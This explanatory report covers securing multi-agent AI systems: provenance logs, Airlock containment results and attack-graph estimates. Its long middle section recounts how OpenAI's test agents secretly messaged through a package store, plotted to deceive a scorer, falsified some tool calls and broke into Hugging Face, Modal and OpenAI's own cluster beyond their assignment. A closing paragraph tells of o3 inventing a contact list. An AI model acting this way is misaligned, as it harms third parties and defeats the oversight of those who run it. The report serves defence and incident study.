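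Even an accurate, complete log is of little use if nobody can find the relevant entries. In an attack simulated by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search of an ordinary log for the relevant safety check returned 79 entries, only one of them correct. Searching a specific field in their structured log returned only the correct entry. The researchers chose the queries and compared their log only with plain text, so commercial logging tools might do much better than the text search.

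Even skilled readers need a second log. In *Hearsay*, language models and people read records of agents' runs. They could identify what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. A reader can convincingly explain a false record. Someone also has to recognize what a warning means, and nobody did when monitoring flagged the agents' activity before the Hugging Face attack.

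### Reconstructing an attack that crosses agents

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent-BOM, a system that turns separate logs into an audit graph, a network of points joined by arrows. Some points represent what an agent has available, such as its model, tools and long-term memory. Others represent what happened during a run, including the agent's inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. The arrows show connections between points, such as an agent reading a memory or sending a message. Labels add security details, such as where text came from and whether software verified the sender.

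The audit software finds a suspicious point or arrow, traces backward to its source, traces forward to its effects, and then applies a rule to decide whether the whole path amounts to an attack. For most kinds of attack, the rule requires a suspicious point or arrow, an untrustworthy source and a real effect on what agents did.

In one test, a planner divided a job between two other agents, and an attacker changed the role and task in the planner's message to the first agent. The audit began with this message because it had failed an integrity check. Tracing backward showed that the planner's own goal didn't match the message, so the message must have been altered after the planner decided on the task. Tracing forward showed the altered task in the first agent's goal, decisions and message to the second agent, whose goal then changed as well.

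This shows the operators that they need to reset both receiving agents and protect the connection between the planner and the first agent, and that resetting the planner would achieve nothing. The receiving agents' action logs alone would have shown two agents following their instructions.

Li and colleagues tested Agent-BOM in OpenClaw, the personal-agent software that AgentWorm infected, with GPT-5 as the model. They staged four attacks that together covered the ten main risks to agents listed by OWASP, a security nonprofit. Agent-BOM reconstructed all four, including one in which an agent saved a deletion command to its memory and carried it out in a later session.

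The tests show that the graph can represent such attacks, but not how reliably an audit using it would find a new one. The researchers wrote their audit rules for the same ten risks they staged, and they report no rates of false alarms or missed attacks. In the three-agent case, the audit started from the failed integrity check, a clue that a real attacker might not leave. Agent-BOM also assumes that nobody can tamper with the software that collects the records, and any step this software misses leaves a gap in the graph.

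Researchers disagree about whether to record an agent's reasoning. Li and colleagues include it because it can help show whether a deletion came from a user's request or a poisoned memory. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and model providers may forbid customers to log it. A compromised agent could also write misleading reasoning, so a record of what the agent read, made by other software, is safer evidence.

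### How Airlock responds to an alert

Investigators can use an audit graph like Agent-BOM's to explain an attack afterwards. Airlock, the system that Zhan and colleagues tested in the smart home, uses a similar graph to contain an attack while the agents are still running.

Airlock starts with a delegation tree. Each computer runs a background program that holds the credentials, and agents must go through it to delegate a task, exchange data or act on the outside world. Permissions can only narrow from one agent to the next, as in *Bounded Agents*, and each task gets a time limit and a quota. The background program can pause one task, hold back one message or withdraw one permission.

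The same program keeps the provenance record, which logs each delegated task, each item an agent reads or writes, and each outside action. A central coordinator combines the logs from all the computers into one graph, with arrows from each output to the agents that read it. The delegation tree can't show these links, because agents in different branches may read the same file. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, Airlock counts everything the agent received as used.

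When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock marks every task that has read it, then everything those tasks produced afterwards, then every task that read any of that, and so on. Whether reading an entry contaminates a task depends on when the task read it. In the office, Records stored the forged account number at 10:04. If Payments read the entry at 10:30, Payments is contaminated. If Reporter read the same entry at 9:50, it saw the old number and can carry on, provided it hasn't since read anything from Payments.

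Airlock's default response is full quarantine, which pauses every contaminated task and blocks its messages and outside actions. This is simple and thorough, but it also stops harmless work, such as Payments answering a question about an unrelated invoice.

The alternative is to find the smallest cut, which is the set of interventions that protects the dangerous actions while interrupting as little healthy work as possible. The operators decide in advance which actions need protection, such as sending money. Airlock gives each possible intervention a score that estimates how much healthy work it would interrupt. It then chooses the set with the lowest total score that leaves no route from a contaminated task to a protected action. Suppose the only such route in the office runs through Payments, that pausing Payments would score 10, and that withdrawing its permission to send money would score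 4. Airlock would withdraw the permission and let Payments continue its other work.

An intervention counts only if it can take effect before the action it is meant to stop:

current time + planning allowance + control delay < time of the action.

By default, the allowance is 0.05 seconds and the control delay is 0.4 seconds. A payment due in two seconds can be prevented, but one due in 0.3 seconds may not be.

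The agents keep working while Airlock calculates the cut, and logs from different computers may arrive out of order. Airlock therefore applies temporary holds where necessary, waits until the logs confirm that its interventions are in force, recalculates the cut and then releases the holds it no longer needs. Zhan and colleagues prove that no contaminated task can carry out a protected action once the logs confirm the cut, as long as the system's assumptions hold. Reaching that point typically took 0.18 seconds in their main tests, and a few bad actions could still happen before then.

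### Stopping one agent or stopping them all

The table shows what happened in the smart home after the late alert, averaged over five runs for each response.

| Response | Bad lamp commands | Contaminated answers | Commands from the unaffected agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut off the planner's future messages | 11 | 33 | 10 |
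| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, smallest cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule achieved nothing because the assistant had already read it. Blocking all device commands protected the lamp but also stopped the agent that had never read the schedule. Full quarantine avoided both problems, but so did stopping the team. The smallest cut let the assistant keep answering questions, but every answer was wrong because the bad schedule was already in its memory. Users would arguably have been better off with no answers. Airlock let the answers through because the researchers hadn't listed them among the actions to protect.

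When the alert came early, the simplest response, blocking the schedule, worked best. It prevented every bad command and kept all 45 answers correct. Airlock also prevented the bad commands, but it stopped the assistant from reading the schedule in only one of five runs under each setting, so it averaged 9 correct answers. Blocking the source is therefore a good choice if no other agent has read its output, and a provenance record can show whether one has.

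Airlock's advantage over stopping the team is clearer in larger systems. Zhan and colleagues also ran workflows with seven agents on three sites, where contamination could cross from one team to another. The second column gives the number of runs, out of 54, in which no contaminated agent carried out a protected action after the alert. The third gives the median share of the healthy work at risk that survived.

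| Response | Runs without later harm | Healthy work kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block the faulty output | 3 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop every task that could depend on the source | 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, smallest cut | 54 | 100% |

The difference between Airlock's two settings is less certain than these medians suggest. Over 48 matched runs, the smallest cut kept an average of 4.3 percentage points more work than full quarantine, which could be due to chance. It was clearly better in ten runs where contaminated agents kept starting new tasks and taking further actions, keeping all the healthy work while full quarantine kept 54%. Full quarantine is simpler, so it seems a sensible default unless an attack is spreading quickly.

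Existing frameworks offer cruder choices. With A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, cancelling the faulty agent prevented later harm in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling every agent prevented it in all 42 but saved none of the work at risk. LangGraph can rerun a workflow from an earlier checkpoint, which also prevented the harm but repeated external actions that had already taken place. In the office, that could mean paying the same invoices twice.

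Most of these tests used scripted agents, so that every response faced the same fault. Zhan and colleagues also ran 161 trials in which language models prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar. In every trial with a corrupted booking, the model that read it accepted it. Without containment, agents running Qwen 3.8 27B carried out 60 wrong actions after the alert, but no model carried out any with either Airlock setting. When the error began with the main planner, full quarantine stopped the assistant from answering, while the smallest cut let it answer five of six questions correctly. Keeping the assistant running was useful because only one booking was wrong.

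A company without provenance records has to guess how far an attack has spread. Let p be the chance that it has gone beyond the first agent, H the further harm if it has, and W the cost of stopping everything. If stopping one agent costs almost nothing, stopping them all is the better choice when

p × H > W.

If a day without the office's agents costs $2,000 and further false payments would cost $50,000, the company should stop everything once p exceeds 4%. A good provenance record largely removes the need to estimate p, because it lists the agents the attack has reached.

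### The conditions for Airlock's guarantee

Airlock can record or stop only the actions that pass through its software. It can't do either if an agent uses its own copy of a password or reaches another agent over a network that the operators overlooked.

The alert also has to identify where the fault began. In the comparisons above, the researchers supplied a correct alert. Airlock's detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in a separate test, typically within about 0.2 seconds, but those faults all involved an agent exceeding its permissions or its time limit. A forged account number does neither, so someone would have to notice it.

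In another 36 runs, the alert identified only a symptom. Airlock traced backward and ranked the possible origins, but always put the symptom first and the true origin second. Containing the symptom was enough in 27 runs but failed in all nine runs of one workflow, where the true origin had also contaminated other branches.

Zhan and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that adapt to evade or attack Airlock. Airlock covers an agent that follows a hidden instruction in an email, but not one whose attacker knows about Airlock and plans around it. Such an attacker might time a payment to go out before any hold could take effect. The attacker might also plant an obvious fault in a file that every agent reads, so that a full quarantine would halt the whole office.

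When Zhan and colleagues ran 63 agents, the central coordinator could not keep up, and logs typically reached it 30 to 90 seconds late. Only 1 of 22 runs was free of harm after the alert. Airlock never wrongly reported that it had contained the fault, but a log that arrives a minute late can't be used to stop an action due in seconds. The researchers suggest dividing the coordinator's work among several machines, but they have not yet tested this.

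### What recording costs

Writing an entry takes very little time. The full system in *Agent Flight Recorder* used about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. Records of a million actions would fill about half a gigabyte. These figures come from simulated actions on one computer, and long messages would need more space.

Recording slows a system more when agents must wait for it. With Airlock, a handoff between agents took 165 to 836 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 50 for a simple version of A2A. Most of this delay came from the underlying software that manages the agents, which took 146 to 582 milliseconds even without the provenance record. Agents spend most of their time on other work, so Airlock's total workflow times ranged from 8.5% shorter to 8.5% longer than A2A's. A system whose agents exchange many short messages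 would slow down more.

The privacy risk is harder to measure, and none of these studies measures it. A log of everything the agents read will contain customers' emails and bank details, possibly including data that no single agent could see in full. Anyone who broke into the log would get all of it, so keeping the log adds to what an attacker can reach.

Encryption reduces this risk. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry's contents with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three actions receives only three keys. The protection depends on the operator's cooperation, since a court order for the key that generates the others would open a whole batch of entries. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a way to delete old personal data without breaking the hash chain. The chain covers fingerprints of the contents, so the company can erase the contents and still prove that each decision took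 place. But erasing the contents early would also remove evidence about an attack that went undiscovered for 84 days.

The largest burden may be human labor, though none of these studies measured how many hours people spent reading logs or handling alerts. A small trial of Airlock gives some idea of the work involved. Three coding assistants revised a document together, and an outdated copy reached one of them three times. Airlock marked 11 of the 22 entries on their shared board as contaminated, because it tracks which agents have seen bad data and can't tell whether the data influenced them. It also recalculated its response 23 times while the agents were repairing the document, since an agent has to read a faulty text to fix it. Zhan and colleagues conclude that a person should be able to declare a repaired text clean. Someone would then have to check each repair, and a hasty approval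 could let the attacker's text back in.

Goli suggests recording in proportion to risk, with less detail for an agent that summarizes public documents than for one that can move money. This requires some care in a multi-agent system, because an agent that can't move money may still be where an attack enters. Intake can't move money, but the forged invoice entered the office through it. Without a record of what Intake read, an investigator could trace the false payment only as far back as Planner.

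## What recorded incidents show about the range of damage

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they had found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

These agents broke in while trying to pass a test, and no outside attacker had compromised them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The incident was therefore an attack by agents. In an attack on a system of agents, such as the AgentWorm infections described earlier, an outsider takes over one agent and uses it to reach the rest. The two kinds need separate treatment because the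 outsider has to get other agents to cooperate, whereas many of OpenAI's agents already had the same goal.

### The test and the shared package store

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the limit of what its models could do, so it turned off the filters that normally block such work. Each agent ran in its own sandbox with no direct connection to the internet.

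OpenAI says in its *Incident Technical Report* (2026) that two models took part in the attack, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model.

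The sandboxes all connected to one internal store of software packages, which ran on Artifactory. Agents needed it to install programs. Until early July, many agents used the same credential for it, so nobody could tell from the credential which agent had done what.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents assigned these tasks kept looking for other ways to pass, and the store was one of the few things they could reach. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

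### What monitoring had flagged

The messages began two months before the attack. On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't find a file it needed and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes.

OpenAI's staff saw signs of this several times, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

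| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
| 27 June | An alert showed agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
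| 5 July | An alert followed a crash of the store. Responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it | They took the store offline, rebuilt it and let the tests resume on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual requests made under the store's identity | They began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

The 27 June alert came 14 days before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. The responders had already learned the two most important facts, that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and that they were using the store to reach other parts of the network.

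OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or its significance at the time. It says this was partly because misbehavior by agents doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and recognizing it can take several specialist teams. The test itself probably contributed too. Agents told to hack produce logs full of hacking, so a network scan during ExploitGym would have looked less alarming than the same scan anywhere else.

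OpenAI has since expanded a system in which models read agents' reasoning and alert staff to signs of misconduct. The company says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but it comes from a retrospective test that OpenAI ran itself. The June alert also reached someone with the authority to act, so an earlier page would have helped only if that person had understood it.

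### Why the message board returned

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, and moved to a fresh copy of the store with none of the old messages. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined started at about 21:00 on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again about three hours later and were exchanging messages again by the following afternoon.

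The repair removed the agents' administrator rights, but Wijk and colleagues found that the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough to leave messages, because the software isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another. Preventing this would have required separate stores or much tighter limits on what agents could write.

Erasing the old messages also didn't erase what the research model had learned. OpenAI says it trained the model during the weeks when agents could use the board, and that the training sometimes rewarded improvised communication. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training, so this explanation rests on OpenAI's account.

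The agents didn't need to remember the old board to start a new one. An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started the main new board without knowing that others had started a different one several hours earlier. It had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed traces of other agents in the store, and left a request for ideas. With thousands of agents in the same position, one of them was likely to discover the channel again.

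### From one request to 700 agents

Three hours after that first request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Much of the early discussion was about how to pass the impossible tasks. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without breaking into anything. But they believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for it, so they set out to deceive the scorer.

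According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data. The agents had got the idea that there was a check from the benchmark's published paper and then repeated it to one another. When a new agent joined with the same task and a larger budget, PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes and told it that the scorer was strict. The new agent then organized hundreds of agents around this false belief. The spread of the belief resembles the contamination described earlier.

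The newcomer became an orchestrator that nobody had appointed. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with the newcomer. Some agents recruited others that were low on budget, persuading them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might help the group.

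The agents often duplicated work and interfered with one another's experiments, so they adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to protect shared equipment. Any agent could post under any name, which led to impersonation, and the agents eventually developed a way to sign messages cryptographically. These signatures would have helped the agents trust each other but would not have helped OpenAI supervise them.

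Agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find details of the scorer there. On 10 July, one agent found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next day, it got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose some of the company's own credentials, which were also on the board within half an hour.

Hundreds of agents then abandoned other projects to join the attack. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they expected it to help everyone cheat and they tended to help other agents.

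On a board with 533 readers, the outbreak condition is met if each reader has more than about a 0.2% chance of joining and passing the idea on. The 90% figure doesn't measure that chance, because most agents saw many messages before they joined and the figure doesn't separate joining from recruiting others. But 90% is so far above 0.2% that a much less cooperative group could still have sustained the attack.

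### What the agents reached and what they damaged

At about 16:00 on 11 July, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of computers managed together). According to OpenAI's report, the agents ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts, databases and messaging system.

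The agents did much less damage than this reach allowed. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to hacking benchmarks. They also read some technical records of customers' searches, but didn't alter any public models or datasets.

Hugging Face still had to close the flaws, rebuild the compromised machines and replace many credentials. The damage stayed limited partly because the agents were looking for information about a test. An attacker with the same access and a different aim could have done far more. The agents modified one private code repository and opened a draft change to it, which never became part of a release. Someone who wanted to harm Hugging Face's users might have tried to hide malicious code in such a change.

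The agents also used two other companies' services on the way. They stored files and credentials in an account belonging to a customer of a company that OpenAI does not name. At Modal, a cloud computing company, they found a customer's application that required no login, took control of the container it ran in, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal says the agents did not breach its own platform or the isolation between customers.

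A week later, on 19 July, agents in a separate test did more damage inside OpenAI. They found cryptographic keys that earlier agents had left in readable parts of the store, used them to give themselves administrator rights again, and took control of the cluster that ran the store. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says these actions didn't contribute to the Hugging Face attack and that the agents never affected customers' data.

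### How the attack ended

The attack on Hugging Face was slowing before anyone deliberately stopped it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including its most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them, but don't know what it was. On 13 July, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents and asked Modal to close off the compromised container.

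When Hugging Face published its first account of the attack, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it didn't yet know who was responsible. It described the attacker as an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The company had detected the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts through security alerts, and the intruders had spread through its clusters over a weekend. Its list of improvements includes getting serious alerts to a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its alerts had been slower before.

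OpenAI traced its agents' activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after they first ran commands there. While investigating the previous day's alert, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

OpenAI then stopped far more than the attack. It blocked ExploitGym entirely, disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 25 July, it had halted all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. The selective containment described earlier would have required a trustworthy record of which agents had read the board. OpenAI had to assemble that record afterwards, so stopping everything was sensible.

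The response on 19 July also shows how fast agents can act after an alert. The alert came at 12:03, agents were reading the stored secrets by 14:43, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37.

### What the investigators could reconstruct

Wijk and colleagues received about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimate that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board.

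The records are less reliable than this coverage suggests. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool calls that agents falsified. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they note that more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. OpenAI, by contrast, says that no attempt it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

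The volume of records also forced the investigators to rely on AI. They spent about $400,000 in computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the records, even though it was one of the two models in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and they can't rule out that it misled them. They also worry that its summaries exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

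Hugging Face faced the same problem on a smaller scale. It recovered logs from the container at Modal and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. Commercial models refused to analyze the logs because they contained real attack commands, so the company used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. The company says the analysis took hours instead of days.

The accounts still differ on some points. OpenAI counts 14 exposed credentials in the agents' first find, and Wijk and colleagues count two. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, since many were already convinced their tasks had no solution. Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face lacked, so their version is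 probably more accurate. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face has since softened its wording about answer keys.

### Coordination or broad credentials

Some commentators thought ordinary security failures explained most of the attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written while OpenAI was still investigating, called the techniques mundane and said the novelty was that an agent had combined them by itself. It also advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until somebody corroborated it. Wijk and colleagues have since independently confirmed much of that account, though they didn't assess how far the intrusion went.

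Hugging Face largely agrees about the techniques. The end of its timeline, reposted by the blogger skybrian, lists the weaknesses as unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud information, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. A capable human could have exploited all of them. A single credential let an agent list about 54 clusters and other destinations on Hugging Face's network, and anyone else who held it could have done the same.

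Broad credentials therefore explain most of how far the agents could get, but coordination made them much more likely to get that far. Suppose an attack requires three discoveries and each agent has an independent 1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, so the chance that at least one of 700 isolated agents succeeds is only about 0.07%. If the 700 agents share what they find, only one agent has to make each discovery, and the group's chance of making all three rises to about 99.7%.

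These numbers are invented, and the real discoveries were less evenly spread. The same agent found the exposed credentials and the first way to extract data, so a few very capable agents might have got quite far alone. Nobody has rerun the test without the message board, which would be the best way to find out. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even a long-running agent could not have done by itself, but their clearest examples come from the projects to deceive the scorer.

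Sharing also extended what individual agents could reach. One GPT-5.6 agent took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read ten rows of a protected dataset. This worked because it was a bearer credential, which anyone who holds it can use. If Hugging Face had tied its credentials to particular machines, posting them on the board would have been far less useful.

The same agents, using the same board, took over one customer's container at Modal and got no further, while at Hugging Face they moved between clusters. This fits the view that a target's internal boundaries largely determine the damage, however well the attackers cooperate. The comparison is only suggestive, because the agents mainly wanted Modal's container as a base and may not have tried hard to get beyond it.

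### What the case says about compromised agents

The incident provides some evidence of what an outsider could do with one compromised agent. OpenAI's agents followed requests that came through an unapproved channel from strangers they could not identify. OpenAI reported that such messages caused agents to deviate from their goals. An attacker who could write to the same board could also have posted requests, and until the agents developed signatures, they would have had little basis to distinguish those requests from genuine ones.

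It also shows that a diagram of approved connections can be badly wrong. The design gave each agent a fan-out of zero, since no agent was supposed to be able to message another, but every agent that could install a package could also reach the others.

The case can't show how often an outsider's instructions would succeed. The agents that joined the attack mostly shared a goal before they met, so nobody had to persuade them. Agents in a company usually have different jobs and aren't trying to cheat on an impossible test. OpenAI's agents were also unusually skilled at hacking, had very large budgets and worked without the normal filters. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

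An attacker could do more than the modest damage done at Hugging Face, where the agents had little reason to delete data, demand a ransom or stay hidden for months.

### Comparing the cases

An outsider used instructions to take over the agents in AgentWorm and in one of Zha and Wang's tests, both described earlier, but not in the OpenAI incident. The table compares these two tests with the four main episodes of that incident.

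| Case | Entry point | Authority involved | What other agents added | Damage | What stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *By agents:* OpenAI's package store, June to July | A flaw in the store | A credential shared by many agents | Methods, and use of the administrator rights that one agent had obtained | Control of the store and an outage | Staff took it offline |
| *By agents:* Hugging Face, July | Exposed user credentials and unsafe dataset processing | Broad, long-lived credentials | Shared discoveries, credentials and labor | Five customer datasets, four code repositories, many stolen credentials | Many runs ended, then Hugging Face shut out the rest |
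| *By agents:* Modal customer, July | An application without a login | Control of one container | Shared instructions for getting in | One container taken over | Modal closed it off at Hugging Face's request |
| *By agents:* OpenAI's cluster, 19 July | Keys left in the store | Administrator rights | The keys, left by earlier agents | 956 secrets read, cluster taken over | Staff stopped the tests and rebuilt the cluster |
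| *On agents:* AgentWorm | A web page, add-on or message | Each victim's own permissions | They passed the instruction on | Harmful tasks in a test network | A sandbox that discards changes |
| *On agents:* Zha and Wang's test | Text given to a restricted agent | The second agent's permission to run commands | The missing permission | Commands run in a test | Software that labels text by origin |

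The effect of coordination is clearest in Zha and Wang's test, where the first agent couldn't run commands, so the damage would have been impossible without the second agent. AgentWorm also needed coordination to spread, although a single infected agent could already do harm on its own computer. Neither attack required a broad shared credential.

Coordination mattered less at Modal, where any one agent that found the open application might have taken it over. At OpenAI's package store, the shared credential and the software flaw were enough to give a single agent administrator rights, but other agents helped keep and extend that access.

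In the takeover of OpenAI's cluster, agents benefited from finding keys that another group had stolen six days earlier. The later agents ran on a different model in a separate test, and OpenAI reports no messages between the two groups. Blocking every message between agents wouldn't have prevented this. OpenAI would have had to find the leftover files or replace the keys so that the stolen ones no longer worked.

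## How security teams estimate the exposure

To find leftover keys before an attacker does, a company needs to know what its agents hold and what they can reach. A security team can build an estimate in five steps:

1. List every agent with its owner, credentials and tools.
2. Draw a graph of which agents can instruct or influence which others.
3. For each agent in turn, trace everything an attacker who controlled it could reach.
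4. Weight the paths by likelihood and the resources by harm.
5. Simulate a compromise and compare the result with the estimate.

Published guidance says a lot about the first step, but there is very little data for the fourth.

### What the inventory should contain

Help Net Security's *How to prioritize AI agent security by business impact* opens with an invented incident in a finance department. An employee connected an agent to a spending application to reconcile invoices, then left the company. The agent kept its permission and could still read suppliers' bank details and contract terms. Its token was valid and the application accepted every call. A list of agents and tools would have looked normal, because the only problem was that the agent no longer had an owner.

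The article recommends examining seven factors:

- what the agent can read, change or delete
- how broad its permissions are, including inherited ones
- how sensitive its data is
- whether outsiders can interact with it
- how its credentials work and how long they last
- who owns it
- which other systems someone could affect through it

The list is practical because a team can look up most of these features without measuring anything, but the article gives no evidence that agents with them cause more incidents.

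The article's rule is to start with agents that combine sensitive data, broad permissions, exposure to outsiders, long-lived credentials and unclear ownership. The rule omits the last factor, the systems an attacker could affect through the agent, so following it would put the office's Planner near the bottom of the queue.

### Drawing the attack graph

An attack graph maps the steps an attacker could take. Each point is something the attacker might control, such as an agent, a password or a database, and each arrow is a step from one point to another. Security teams drew these graphs for computer networks long before they used agents. In a network graph, an arrow might represent a software flaw that lets an intruder on the mail server read a database password. An arrow between agents may not require a flaw, because a message is enough if the recipient acts on it.

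The graph should include indirect links. In the office, Planner exchanges messages with each of the other four agents, which makes eight arrows. If all five agents can also read and write files in one shared folder, each can influence the other four, and the total rises to 20 arrows. A diagram of who assigns work to whom would leave out the links through the folder.

An outcome that depends on two agents, such as leaking bank details through Records and Reporter, needs its own node in the graph. The attacker reaches that node only after reaching both agents.

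To find the worst case for an attack on an agent, the team starts at that agent, adds everything its arrows lead to, and repeats until nothing new appears. AuthorityLens, described earlier, does a similar search for coding tools. In the office, every agent can send messages to Planner, so the worst case is 100 actions wherever the attack starts, which doesn't help the company decide which agent to fix first.

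### The office with probabilities

Suppose Planner has a 0.5 chance of passing on an instruction from a compromised Intake. If Planner passes it on, each of the three workers (Records, Payments and Reporter) has a 0.6 chance of following it. Each worker therefore follows the attacker's instruction with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

Expected reach is the average number of actions the attacker could reach over many such attacks. Intake has 10 actions of its own and the workers have 90 between them, so the expected reach is

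10 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 90 = 37.

To compare starting points, suppose also that any compromised agent has a 0.5 chance of swaying Planner and that a compromised Planner has a 0.6 chance of swaying any agent, including Intake.

| Agent the attacker controls | Own actions | Worst-case reach | Expected reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intake | 10 | 100 | 37 |
| Payments | 20 | 100 | 44 |
| Reporter | 30 | 100 | 51 |
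| Records | 40 | 100 | 58 |
| Planner | 0 | 100 | 60 |

Planner, which has no permissions, now ranks as the most dangerous agent if compromised, and Intake as the least. But these figures assume that the attacker already controls the agent, and Intake is much easier to compromise because it reads mail from strangers. If the monthly chance of compromise is 5% for Intake and 0.5% for Planner, Intake contributes 0.05 × 37 = 1.85 expected actions a month and Planner only 0.005 × 60 = 0.30. The company should probably start with Intake's connection to Planner.

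### Workers that fail together

Two offices can have the same expected reach and very different chances of a total loss. If the three workers respond independently, an attack that starts with Intake sways all of them with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.108. If they always respond alike, the probability is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

Now suppose the company improves the workers' checks, so that Planner's instruction sways each of them with probability 0.1. Expected reach falls to 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 90 = 14.5.

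| Chance that Planner sways a worker | Expected reach | All three fall, if independent | All three fall, if always together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 37 | 10.8% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 14.5 | 0.05% | 5% |

The better the workers' checks, the more it matters whether they fail together. Workers responding alike makes a total loss about three times as likely when the checks are weak, and 100 times as likely when they are strong. The worst-case reach stays at 100 because better checks make the attacker's path less likely to work but don't remove it.

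Using different models for the workers should help, though probably less than a company might hope. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. This suggests that separate models share many weaknesses, although giving the same wrong answer is different from obeying the same hidden instruction.

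Reid and colleagues also describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

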